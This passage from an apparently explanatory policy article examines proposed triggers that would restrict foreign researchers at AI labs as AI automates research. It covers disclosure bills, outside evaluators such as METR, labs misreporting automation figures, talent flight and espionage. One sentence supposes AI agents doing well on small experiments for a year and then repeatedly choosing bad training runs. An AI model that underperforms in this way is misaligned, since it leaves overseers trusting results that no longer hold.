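Officials would depend on the labs for most of the evidence. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish figures such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI versus people, but they don't want a law requiring it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries would help, but they might not show whether a lab could do without its researchers.

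A lab that wanted to keep its foreign staff could have a person approve every experiment, then report that people were still in charge. A competitor with few foreign researchers might exaggerate how much of its research is automated to trigger the rule. An outside evaluator such as METR could check both claims, but only with more access and fewer redactions than it had at Anthropic.

The evidence could also arrive too late. At Tadepalli's estimated rate, the share of research tasks that only people can do would fall from 50% to 14% in six months. A government that took six months to collect figures and agree on a response would be acting on outdated figures. Officials could approve the later steps in advance and let them start automatically, but a step triggered by a bad measurement would then take effect just as quickly.

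If the triggers apply to one lab at a time and Anthropic reaches the third step before OpenAI, Anthropic's foreign researchers might move to OpenAI with what they know. Applying the triggers to the whole country would prevent this, but OpenAI could lose people it still needs. Published triggers also give people advance warning. A Chinese researcher who expects to lose access next year may accept an offer from Beijing now, and a spy may steal what he can before then.

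Finally, officials may not reverse a step when the evidence changes. Agents might do well on small experiments for a year and then repeatedly choose bad training runs. By then, some companies would have contracts to run the guarded sites, and no official would want to be blamed for readmitting someone who turned out to be a spy. An expiry date forces officials to decide again, but after a scandal like the one at OpenAI, they might renew the rule regardless of the automation figures.
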